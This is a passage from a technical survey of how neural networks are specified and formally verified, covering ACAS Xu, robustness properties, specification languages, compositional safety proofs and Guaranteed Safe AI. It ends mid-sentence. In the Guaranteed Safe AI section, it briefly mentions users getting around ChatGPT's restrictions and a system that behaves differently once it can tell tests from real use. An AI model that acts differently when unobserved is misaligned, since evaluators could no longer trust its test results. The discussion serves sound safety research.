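| Intruder B | 20 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 27 | 21 | 27 |

The network and the table give the same turn for each intruder taken alone, left for A and right for B, but their total scores give opposite turns. Christensen and colleagues trained the networks in Safety Nets (2026) on the advisory alone, without the scores, because this produced smaller systems.

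A network might also be better than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks of Julian and colleagues had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. The difference is small, but in one encounter the network alerted seven seconds earlier and avoided a near-collision that the table did not. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smoother behaviour between the table's points. If they are right, rounding every input discards the improvement, and anyone who wants the network for this reason needs a specification other than agreement with the table.

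For single intruders, where there is a finite table that everyone accepts, an exact compression such as a decision diagram is the better choice. It leaves no errors to find or store, and an engineer can check it against every entry in the table.

### Comparing a compressed network with its original

The reference function can also be another network. Engineers often compress a trained network by giving it fewer units, or quantise it by storing its weights with fewer bits, and they want to know how far the new version can differ from the old one.

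Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, join the two networks into one. Both halves receive the same input, and an extra layer subtracts one output from the other. A verifier then bounds the size of this difference over a whole region of inputs, which gives a number ε such that

‖original(x) − compressed(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the region.

Hardware engineers compare two circuits in much the same way, except that they normally require the difference to be zero.

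Xiang and Shao used the bound to speed up other proofs. They compressed 27 of the ACAS Xu networks from six layers of 50 units to two layers of 10, then tried to prove property 3 on the small networks with a safety margin of ε. If the proof succeeds on a small network, the property also holds for the original. It succeeded for 18 of the 27, and in one case the check took 0.2 seconds instead of 94. These times seem to exclude the work of finding ε, which requires analysing a joined network that contains the large one.

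The other nine cases were inconclusive. Three of those networks violate property 3, and they are the three that Katz and colleagues had left out of it. For the other six, the property holds but ε was too large to show it. *MUC-G4* (2025) instead verifies compressed networks incrementally, and also uses ACAS Xu as a test case.

The network can give a different advisory from the original even when ε is small. Each score can move by up to ε, so the gap between the best two can shrink by up to 2ε. The advisory is certain to stay the same only if the original gap was larger than 2ε, and in many ACAS Xu states the best two scores are close. An engineer who needs identical advisories must therefore prove that directly, or prove that every gap in the region exceeds 2ε. A faithful copy also reproduces the original's errors, so closeness to the original does not make the advisories correct.

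### When the table is wrong

The same limit applies to the table. While working on their networks, Julian and colleagues found that the existing table often interrupted a turn with "clear of conflict" before the danger had passed, and they switched to an updated table. A network proved equal to the old table would have had the same fault, even though the proof was valid.

An error in the table can come from the designers' choice of costs, their model of how aircraft move, or the spacing of the points. Even a table without these errors minimises expected cost, which does not rule out every collision. The table is therefore less authoritative than an ISA. A chip that does what its ISA specifies is correct by definition, but two aircraft can collide while one of them follows the table exactly. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found such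 collisions for the early networks, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line.

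## Specifying a network when no reference function exists

Most networks have no table that defines their correct outputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a network that drives a car from camera images and must slow the car as soon as a stop sign appears. A formula for this requirement would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour that a stop sign can have in an image. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector instead of training one.

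Without a reference function, engineers write partial properties, which restrict a network's outputs without fixing all of them. Such a property is incomplete if an unacceptable network can satisfy it. For example, a good driving network satisfies the specification "brake whenever there is a stop sign", but so does a network that brakes all the time.

This completeness test can show that a specification is incomplete, but not that it is complete. One bad network that meets the specification is enough to prove it incomplete, and we can recognize some bad networks without defining good driving, such as one that never moves the car. If we can't think of a bad network, there may still be one. Whether a specification is complete also depends on its purpose. An ISA completely specifies what instructions compute, but a chip can meet it and still leak secrets through timing.

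### Local robustness

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. Given an example x*, a radius ε and a network that assigns labels, it requires that

for every x, if distance(x, x*) ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(x*).

The distance is usually the largest change in any one input value. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, every pixel may change at once, each by up to 5 percent of the range. For a network that outputs numbers, the specification instead requires that the output change by no more than some δ.

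Proving this property rules out adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ very slightly from x* but get a different answer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the formula covers inputs that are not in any dataset.

The robustness formula compares the network only with itself. If the network classifies an image of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a robustness proof around that image shows that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. People verifying networks avoid this by choosing labeled examples that the network already classifies correctly.

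The neighbourhoods also cover very little, and this problem is harder to avoid. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured distances in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Any two images of the same digit were considerably more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest radius used in the 2021 competition for neural network verifiers. Proofs around all 60,000 training images would therefore cover none of the test images. A larger radius does not help, because the neighbourhoods would then contain adversarial examples. Geng and colleagues show an adversarial example that the network reads as an 8, only 0.2 from a training image of a 1, while the test image they use for comparison is much further from that training image.

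Robustness queries fail the completeness test. A network could be correct on every image within 0.05 of a training image and wrong on all others, so it would pass every query and still be wrong on almost every image it received in use.

The distance is also a poor measure of similarity. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, the largest change the measure allows, although a person would barely notice the shift. Geng and colleagues ask whether an image and a cropped copy of it should count as similar, and whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should, but no standard definition answers either question.

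Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried to use local robustness on a real task. They trained a network to steer a small robot along a Lego road by finding the centre of the track in a picture 112 pixels wide. When each pixel could change by 0.001, their tool could prove only that the horizontal coordinate would lie between 9 and 107. At 0.01 the range was 1 to 112, the whole width of the picture. They take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but such tools overestimate the range of possible outputs, so the true range may be narrower. Their broader conclusion, which holds in either case, is that engineers can usually state robustness only around images they already have, which leaves no real guarantee for new ones.

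### Properties that cover every input

Some properties need no chosen examples. Monotonicity requires that raising one input never lowers the output:

if x and x′ differ only in input i, and xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A bank might require this of a network that scores loan applications, with income as input i. Xie and colleagues give a similar formula for fairness, which requires that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, get the same result. Like a leakage contract for a processor, both properties compare two runs, so a verifier must reason about two copies of the network at once.

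A proof of either property rules out a class of faults for every input. But a network that gives every applicant the same score satisfies both properties. A network can also satisfy the fairness formula and still discriminate through another input, such as a postcode, that is closely related to the sensitive one.

Requiring robustness around every possible input is too strong, because only a network that gives every image the same label could satisfy it. If a network labels one image "cat" and another "dog", the first can be changed into the second in steps smaller than ε. The label must change at some step, and the property fails there. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a weaker version that permits such changes, but only for inputs close to the boundary between two labels.

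A property that must hold for every input also covers inputs that no camera would produce. Xie and colleagues asked a verifier to prove that a digit-recognition network is always confident in its answers. Many of the counterexamples were random noise, and none looked like a digit. These counterexamples refute the property, but they give an engineer little reason to change the network.

### Activation patterns

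Geng and colleagues wanted regions larger than a small neighbourhood that still contain real images, and they took them from the network itself. For a given input, each ReLU in a network is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero. An activation pattern lists some units that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. In a toy network with six units that sorts points into red and green, every green training point follows the pattern

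(active, free, inactive, active, inactive, active).

To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run the network on all the training images of a 1 and count how often each unit is active. A unit joins the active list if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and the inactive list if it is active for at most 1 − δ. Lowering δ adds units to the lists, so the pattern becomes stricter and fewer images follow it. These are the counts for the MNIST test set:

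| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

The specification is then that the network outputs 1 for every input that follows the pattern. With δ at 1.00, the solver found counterexamples. With δ at 0.99, it proved the specification over the whole input space. The inputs that follow this pattern include 84 percent of the test images of a 1, while the neighbourhoods of training images include none. For the other digits, between 71 and 82 percent of the test images follow the corresponding pattern, but Geng and colleagues report in full only the proof for the digit 1.

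Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with neighbourhoods. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they took seven images for which a verifier had already found adversarial examples. When they also required inputs to follow a pattern, they could prove robustness for three of the seven at ten times the usual radius, though only against one wrong label per image. The adversarial examples still fool the network, but they do not follow the pattern, so the theorem no longer covers them. The result is useful if the deployed system checks whether each input follows the pattern and treats the answer as unproved when it does not. Geng and colleagues propose something similar, using patterns as certificates for individual predictions.

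They call the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, which is too generous because the pattern comes from the network under test. The theorem shows that the network labels every input with this pattern a 1, but not that all those inputs are 1s. If a network had learned to call any thin vertical stroke a 1, a picture of a lamp post might follow the pattern, and the proof would certify the wrong answer. Even on MNIST, four test images that are not 9s follow the δ = 0.99 pattern for a 9.

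Hosabettu and colleagues warned of the same circularity in processor proofs, and Centaur avoided it with an independent x86 model. For the network, the only independent information is the labels on the training images. The pattern is also specific to one set of weights, so retraining the network means finding a new pattern and proving a new theorem.

### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues look for independence in another network. They train a specification network g only to detect stop signs, and require of the driving network f that

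for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This is an ordinary property of inputs and outputs, and a verifier can check it by treating the two networks as a single large network. It replaces the missing definition of a stop sign with whatever g detects. The table shows the consequences for four invented images.

| Image | g | f | Formula | Is the driving right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
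| Clear stop sign | yes | decelerates | holds | Yes |
| Clear stop sign | yes | carries on | fails | No |
| Stop sign covered in snow | no | carries on | holds | No |
| Red balloon | yes | carries on | fails | Yes |

The balloon causes a false alarm, which wastes some of an engineer's time. The snow-covered sign is much worse, because both networks miss it and the proof succeeds. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f and preferably giving it a different architecture. They suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply specification networks as references. These measures make shared errors less likely but cannot rule them out, since two teams may both have collected their photographs in summer. Intel had a similar failure when a circuit and its specification both reused older material and omitted the same design change.

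Xie and colleagues tested the idea on German traffic signs and on MNIST, with one detector for each kind of sign or digit. The property required the main network to output a class whenever the detector for that class recognised it. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied it. On the digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. The networks had only about a dozen units in each hidden layer, and the traffic-sign images were only 16 pixels square. Xie and colleagues think this low resolution explains why the traffic-sign networks passed. It also matters how often the detectors answer "yes", because a detector that never does makes the property true of any network.

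A specification network can also restrict a property to realistic inputs. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. It tends to rebuild images less accurately when they differ from its training images, so a small difference between an image and its copy suggests that the image is realistic. When they limited the confidence property to images with a small difference, the counterexamples they showed looked like digits instead of noise. However, the autoencoder may also exclude rare but real images, which are the ones a network is most likely to get wrong.

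### Languages for writing specifications

Several of these properties were hard even to write down. Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed the standard tools as they stood in January 2025, when a user normally supplied the property in the query language VNN-LIB and the network in a file format named ONNX. They found four weaknesses:

- **Expressiveness.** A query could refer to only one network and could not mention its hidden units. That excluded both the stop-sign property and activation patterns, and properties that compare two runs needed special tools. Users also had to negate each property by hand.
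- **Length.** Local robustness fits on one line of mathematics, but for a small image it took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.
- **Meaning.** Neither format had a formal semantics, so users had no definition against which to check that a file expressed what they intended. The ONNX manual explained convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence.
- **Data.** A query had no way to refer to a dataset, although many specifications have the form "for every image in this collection".

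An unclear specification matters most to someone judging a proof. A processor engineer can run an ISA model on known programs to see whether it behaves as intended, as Kan and Ertel did. Thousands of lines of numerical bounds are much harder to read or test, and a mistake in them can lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages that address these problems. CAISAR can refer to several networks and to datasets, and it translates one specification for many verifiers. Vehicle works with fewer verifiers, but it checks before verification that the sizes of images and outputs match, and it can pass its results to a theorem prover for use in a larger proof. Both let an engineer define a term such as "valid image" once and reuse it. VNN-LIB 2.0 followed in 2026, so a reviewer should check which version a tool accepts. Any of these languages makes a property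 easier to state and review, but an engineer still has to work out what defines a concept such as a stop sign.

### Behaviour documents

Developers have written specifications in ordinary prose for language models that answer questions. The best known is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made the change because models, as they become more capable, need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address.

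The Model Spec has something in common with an ISA. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", because it sets out the intended behaviour and leaves out the details of training. It also has rules of precedence. For example, a safety rule outranks a user's request for help with making a bomb, but a default rule against abuse gives way if a user asks the model to insult them for fun.

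A solver still cannot check it, because verification needs a condition on numbers and the document's terms have not been translated into one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), for example, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, but nobody has a formula for which consequences are foreseeable. OpenAI's own standard for a good rule relies on human readers, one of whom should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. The company also acknowledges that a general value such as honesty does not settle what a model should do in every case.

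The Model Spec deliberately leaves room for judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally or privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may mention that they could regret it, but the user decides. The spec doesn't define how strongly or how often the model should object. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. In terms of the completeness test, two models could agree on every example in the document and still behave very differently when honesty conflicts with care.

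Developers test their models against these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of scenarios for measuring how well a model follows the Model Spec. OpenAI says the set is meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of representative examples. Like any set of tests, it shows only what a model does in those scenarios. If another language model grades the answers, that model acts as a specification network and may share the errors of the model it grades.

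OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document and that training cannot cover every situation. It treats a mismatch as a serious bug, but may fix it by changing either the model or the document, so anyone who measures a model against the document should record which version they used. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for Claude to read, similarly warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow such documents and explain how they ensure it. Those reports would give outsiders evidence about a model's usual behaviour, but not a guarantee for every input.

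### Is the specification as hard as the task?

Geng and colleagues argue that writing a proper specification over a network's inputs is "no easier than directly programming a solution". Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, call the task hard, and "perhaps even impossible" if it involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. They ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes people from other objects, but don't provide one.

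For a recognition task, a complete specification that a computer can evaluate is already a solution, although perhaps a slow one. Suppose S(x, y) is such a specification for digits, true exactly when y is the right label for image x. There are only ten possible labels, so a program can recognise a digit by trying each label and returning the one that makes S true.

The argument works only when there are few possible answers. When the answer is long, checking it can be far easier than finding it. A small program can check a mathematical proof that took people years to find, so a network that writes proofs has a clear specification even though nobody could program its behaviour directly. Since the checker can examine each proof as it arrives, nobody needs to verify the network. A request for advice has endless possible answers, and no program can recognise the good ones.

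The argument also does not apply to partial properties. Hardware engineers write many of these as assertions, conditions that should always hold in a design. For example, a queue should never accept an entry when it is full. Although no collection of assertions defines a correct processor, a violated assertion reveals a definite bug. Seshia and colleagues count searching for violations in simulation as a form of formal verification, even though finding none does not prove that the assertions hold. Partial properties have been useful for networks too. For example, checking property 8 exposed an error in an ACAS Xu network.

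Nobody should expect a complete specification of stop-sign recognition, but proving a partial property still rules out a specific fault. Such proofs guarantee less for networks than for hardware, however. An assertion about a queue applies to every state the chip can reach, while a robustness proof applies only to a tiny region around one image. Hardware engineers also have an ISA that specifies what their assertions leave out, whereas for a stop-sign network there are only test results.

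Seshia and colleagues propose changing what to specify. For example, an engineer can state precisely that a moving car should keep a minimum distance from other objects, without defining what those objects look like.

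## Deriving the network's specification from the system around it

An engineer can also start from a requirement on the whole system, such as "stay on the road", and work backwards to what the network must do. The specification then comes from the software and physics around the network, so it is partly independent of the network.

### One property for two proofs

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the ordinary software that calls it, and W is a model of the physical world. The safety requirement, Φ, applies to the whole system. Their method is to find a property ψ of the network alone and prove two statements:

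```
1.  ψ(N)
2.  for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))
```

A network solver proves the first, and people prove the second in a theorem prover. Because f can be any function, the second proof doesn't use the network's weights. Substituting N for f then gives Φ(W(S(N))).

ψ does the same job as Centaur's uop specification. The component has to meet it, and the proof about the larger system uses it in place of the component. If ψ is too weak to make the system safe, the second proof fails, and if ψ demands too much, the network will not satisfy it. A uop specification gives one result for each set of operands, whereas ψ usually allows a range of outputs, so it is only a partial property. But the freedom it leaves cannot violate Φ, because the second proof covers every function that satisfies ψ.

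All this depends on both proofs using the same ψ. Daggitt and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to divide a proof this way, and its researchers joined the two halves with pen and paper. Vehicle, the specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed, instead translates a single statement of ψ into queries for a solver, a penalty used in training the network, and code for a theorem prover.

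### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, took a verification problem from 1990 and replaced its hand-written controller with a network. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step the car takes a reading of its sideways position, and the controller f uses the new reading and the previous one to change its sideways velocity:

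```
new wind speed = wind speed + wind shift
new position   = position + velocity + new wind speed
new reading    = new position + sensor error
new velocity   = velocity + f(new reading, old reading)
```

Everything starts at 0, the middle of the road. Φ states that the position always stays between −3 and 3, provided that the wind speed never changes by more than 1 in a step and the sensor error is never more than 0.25. The property ψ is that

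|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25,

where x is the new reading and y the old one.

Suppose the car has just moved from p₀ to p₁. At the same velocity and in the same wind, it would move by p₁ − p₀ again and reach 2p₁ − p₀. The controller can bring it back to the middle by changing the velocity by the opposite amount, p₀ − 2p₁. Since the controller has only readings of the position, its best choice is y − 2x, where x is the current reading and y is the previous one. ψ allows an error of up to 1.25 in either direction. After readings of 1 and then 1.5, for example, the ideal change is −2, and ψ allows anything between −3.25 and −0.75.

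If d is the next wind shift and r₀ and r₁ are the two readings, the next position is

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + f(r₁, r₀) + d.

Each position equals its reading minus the sensor error, so p₀ = r₀ − e₀ and p₁ = r₁ − e₁. Substituting these gives

p₂ = [f(r₁, r₀) + 2r₁ − r₀] − 2e₁ + e₀ + d.

ψ keeps the part in square brackets below 1.25 in size. The other terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1, so p₂ is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 units from the middle, and the car is still on the road. The next reading is therefore within 3.25, which is the range of inputs that ψ covers, so the same argument applies at the next step. The first step can move the car by at most 1, and induction covers every later step.

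The calculation determines both numbers in ψ, whereas someone verifying local robustness has to choose a radius. The 3.25 is the edge of the road plus the largest sensor error, and the 1.25 is what remains of the 3 units after subtracting the allowances for wind and sensor error. If the sensor error could reach 0.3, the controller could miss the ideal value by only 1.1 instead of 1.25. An engineer can use the same calculation to find how much a better sensor would relax the requirements on the network.

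In this case, working backwards also produces a good controller, f(x, y) = y − 2x, which needs no network. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the problem is easy and that their network, with over 20,000 units, is "complete overkill". They suggest adding other goals, such as points on the road that the car should pass through. A network could then pursue those goals in any way that satisfies ψ, and the safety proof would stay the same.

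### Four theorem provers and a medical device

The 2022 proof used the theorem prover Agda. By 2026 Vehicle could also export ψ to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in all four. None of the provers contains the network or checks the solver's proof of ψ. In Rocq and Imandra, ψ is an axiom, and in Isabelle/HOL it is a named assumption. Agda calls Vehicle, which looks up the solver's stored result and checks that the network file has not changed. The final theorem therefore depends on the solver and on Vehicle's translation, and a reviewer should look for ψ among its assumptions.

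The harder example in the 2026 paper is a device that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic. Its network computes a dose from the drug's concentration in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Φ is the requirement that the concentration never exceed a safe limit, no matter how many doses the device gives.

The concentration from a single dose D rises to a peak and then falls. After time t it is

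C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and V is the volume of blood. The proof assumes that the device waits at least until one dose has peaked before giving the next. Every earlier dose is then wearing off, so the total cannot exceed the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose. That gives ψ:

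present concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

The files Vehicle generated use kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a concentration limit of 30. With these values, each unit of the drug raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415, so a patient whose concentration is 20 could safely receive about 240 units.

The proof that ψ implies Φ is an induction on the number of doses. It takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq and relies heavily on the prover's calculus library. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a neural network keeps a continuously changing system safe for unlimited time. Automatic tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together rarely go beyond a few hundred time steps.

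The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the team built it to show that some network could satisfy ψ. ψ does not require the treatment to work, so a network that gave every patient a negligible dose would also satisfy it. The model represents the body as a single volume of blood, which is a considerable simplification.

The property that the solver proved also differs slightly from ψ, the one that the system proof uses, because the team adapted ψ to how the solver handles strict inequalities. In the generated file, once the concentration is within 1 percent of the limit, the solver's property requires only a dose below 0.001. A patient exactly at the limit could then exceed it by about 0.00004. This is medically irrelevant, but ψ forbids it, so a reviewer should compare the two properties.

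### When the input is an image

The car's network receives two numbers, and an equation relates each of them to the car's position. The picture from an aircraft's camera depends on the light, the weather and the state of the paint on the ground as well as the aircraft's position, and no such equation exists for it.

Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways has this problem. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading from a picture of the taxiway. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

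Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, separated the controller and aircraft from the camera and network. An algorithm then computed the weakest assumption about the camera and network that keeps the controller and aircraft safe. "Weakest" means that the assumption rules out nothing unnecessarily, so the whole system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy it. The algorithm does not use the network. It works backwards from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, and forbids any estimate that would make such a state unavoidable.

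In the simplest version of the model, position and heading each have three possible values: left, centre or right for the position, and left, straight or right for the heading. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. If it goes straight, it will leave the taxiway, and if it turns right, it will exceed 35 degrees, so it has to turn left. The network may therefore give any of the three estimates that make the controller turn left:

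| Estimated position | Estimated heading | Correct estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes |
| Right | Straight | No |
| Centre | Right | No |

An incorrect estimate is acceptable if it leads to a safe command. Boeing has used requirements like this to help work out what the network should do.

The assumptions are also small. The simplest has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 possible positions, the assumption has 301 states, the model has 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds.

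This completes the second proof but not the first, which would show that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider that proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can describe the camera and its surroundings precisely enough. Instead, they check the assumption with a run-time monitor that stops the system if the network's estimates violate it.

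The monitor cannot use the aircraft's true position, because the system has only the network's estimates of it. But each command moves the modelled aircraft in exactly one way, so the starting point and the commands so far determine where the aircraft is. Wind or a slippery surface could make a real aircraft move differently, and the guarantee would then no longer apply. The monitor may also stop the aircraft often. When the team analysed it using TaxiNet's measured error rates, the probability of a stop approached 1 as the journey grew longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network.

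### Replacing the network with its error rates

Those error rates come from Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. These are the results for heading:

| Actual heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
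|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, the network estimated the heading correctly for 70 percent of the images and the position for 62 percent. The team replaced the camera and network with a random choice with these probabilities. A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a system is to reach a given state, could then compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, because the model's size does not depend on the network's.

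The result depends on the images being representative and on conditions not changing over time, both of which Păsăreanu and colleagues assume. The model also makes a fresh random choice at every step, whereas a low sun could cause the same error in many pictures in a row, which is more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with part of this problem by dividing the images into bright and dark ones, measuring error rates for each group and analysing runs of 20 steps in each condition. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) takes another approach and fits the contract to the actual perception system, which TaxiNet's weakest assumptions do not take into account.

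### Combining proofs with tests

A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee the component must meet when that assumption holds. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts supported by different kinds of evidence. The user can prove a contract in the theorem prover Lean, test it in simulation or assume it, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it. The tool then computes a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

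The first example is a car that must brake automatically before it gets too close to the car in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera system based on machine learning, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera system has no accuracy guarantee.

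If both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate. The median then lies between them or equals one of them, so it is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. The proof covers 35 percent of the simulated situations without assuming anything about the network, so all the testing can focus on the other 65 percent.

Vin and colleagues compared this with testing the perception system in every situation, and repeated the comparison for a drone flying along a wall in wind. They gave both methods eight hours of simulation. The table shows the proved lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour.

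| | Confidence | Testing every situation | Proof and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 99.8% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 99.9% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the braking car, the combined method gave a better bound after 15 minutes than testing everything gave after eight hours.

Combining contracts lowers the guaranteed probability. If one contract holds with probability at least p and another with probability at least q, both hold with probability at least p + q − 1, and the confidence levels multiply. The car example assumes, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the brakes respond properly at least 99 percent of the time, which takes one percentage point off the final bound. A system with many uncertain parts could end up with a bound too low to be useful.

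The figures come from simulated vehicles. The "camera" contains no network and adds random noise to the true distance. The researchers leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. They wrote the car's Lean proofs by hand, which took a long time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, which was about as complex, in a few minutes. The tool generates the theorem statements itself, and Lean checks the proofs.

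### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same approach for AI in general, including systems more capable than people. They ask for three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

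They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance, partly because people will look for inputs that the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its restrictions within a day of its release. Testing also relies on a system behaving in use as it did in the tests, and a system that can tell the two apart may not.

The proposal is still mostly a plan. Within a year of its publication, one supporter conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet and pointed to projects with funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. Some of the researchers involved were waiting for AI to get better at writing proofs. It since has, as the drone proofs and Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries show, but world models have not become correspondingly easier to build. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng,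 Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists the accuracy of such abstractions as an open problem, even for vehicles and drones.

### Can anyone trust a world model?

A proof can compare a model only with another formal description, so no proof can establish that a model matches the world. In the car example, a proof cannot show that the wind speed never changes by more than 1. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI consider this a fundamental weakness. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, names Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive critiques.

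Supporters reply that the model does not have to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to over-approximate the world where possible, meaning it should allow everything that can happen and perhaps more. The car's model does this for the wind by allowing any change of up to 1 instead of predicting the next gust. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach does not promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can limit the probability of harm.

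An over-approximation that is too broad can make a proof impossible. If the car's model allowed the wind speed to change by more than 2.25 in a step, the wind and sensor errors could use up the whole 3 units, and the proof would fail for every controller. The car and the vancomycin device do have useful proofs, so a commenter on the post was too sweeping in calling it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models broad enough to be sound and still prove something useful from them. But both examples have only a few variables and well-understood equations. Another commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology to prove that an AI system will not manipulate people. That objection is much harder to answer, because no equations describe a person's response to a message the way a few constants describe how a patient's blood absorbs a drug.

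The guarantee is conditional, so engineers still have reason to monitor whether its conditions hold. This answers the first commenter's further argument that planning to monitor a system would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. Intel's engineers monitored their assumptions about the rest of the chip during simulation. Zheng and colleagues, who are not writing about Guaranteed Safe AI, similarly recommend treating world models as "assurance boundaries rather than unquestionable ground truth". They want a perception component to report that its output is unknown or degraded when its assumptions fail. This helps only if the system can detect the failure in time to respond safely.

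One reply to the first commenter accepted much of the criticism but defended using proofs to make software more secure. Software is the most favourable case for proof because a program's "world" is largely a processor, whose world model is its instruction set architecture (ISA). Engineers build the chip to match that model and can prove that it does. Patients are not built to match the equation for vancomycin, so the evidence for that equation has to come from measurement.

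## Proving a network lemma: solvers, size and deployed arithmetic

The safety proof for the car in a crosswind relies on one fact about the network, that its output stays within 1.25 of an ideal value for every pair of readings between −3.25 and 3.25. A neural network verifier has to prove this without trying every pair, because there are infinitely many.

Nearly all the difficulty comes from the activation functions. Without ReLUs, a network would be a linear function, and a program could use the signs of the weights to find its largest value over a range of inputs. Each ReLU adds a bend at the point where it switches on. Modern verifiers handle these bends by combining quickly computed bounds, tighter bounds and case splits. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how.

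### Two ReLUs that cancel

Take a network with one input x and let

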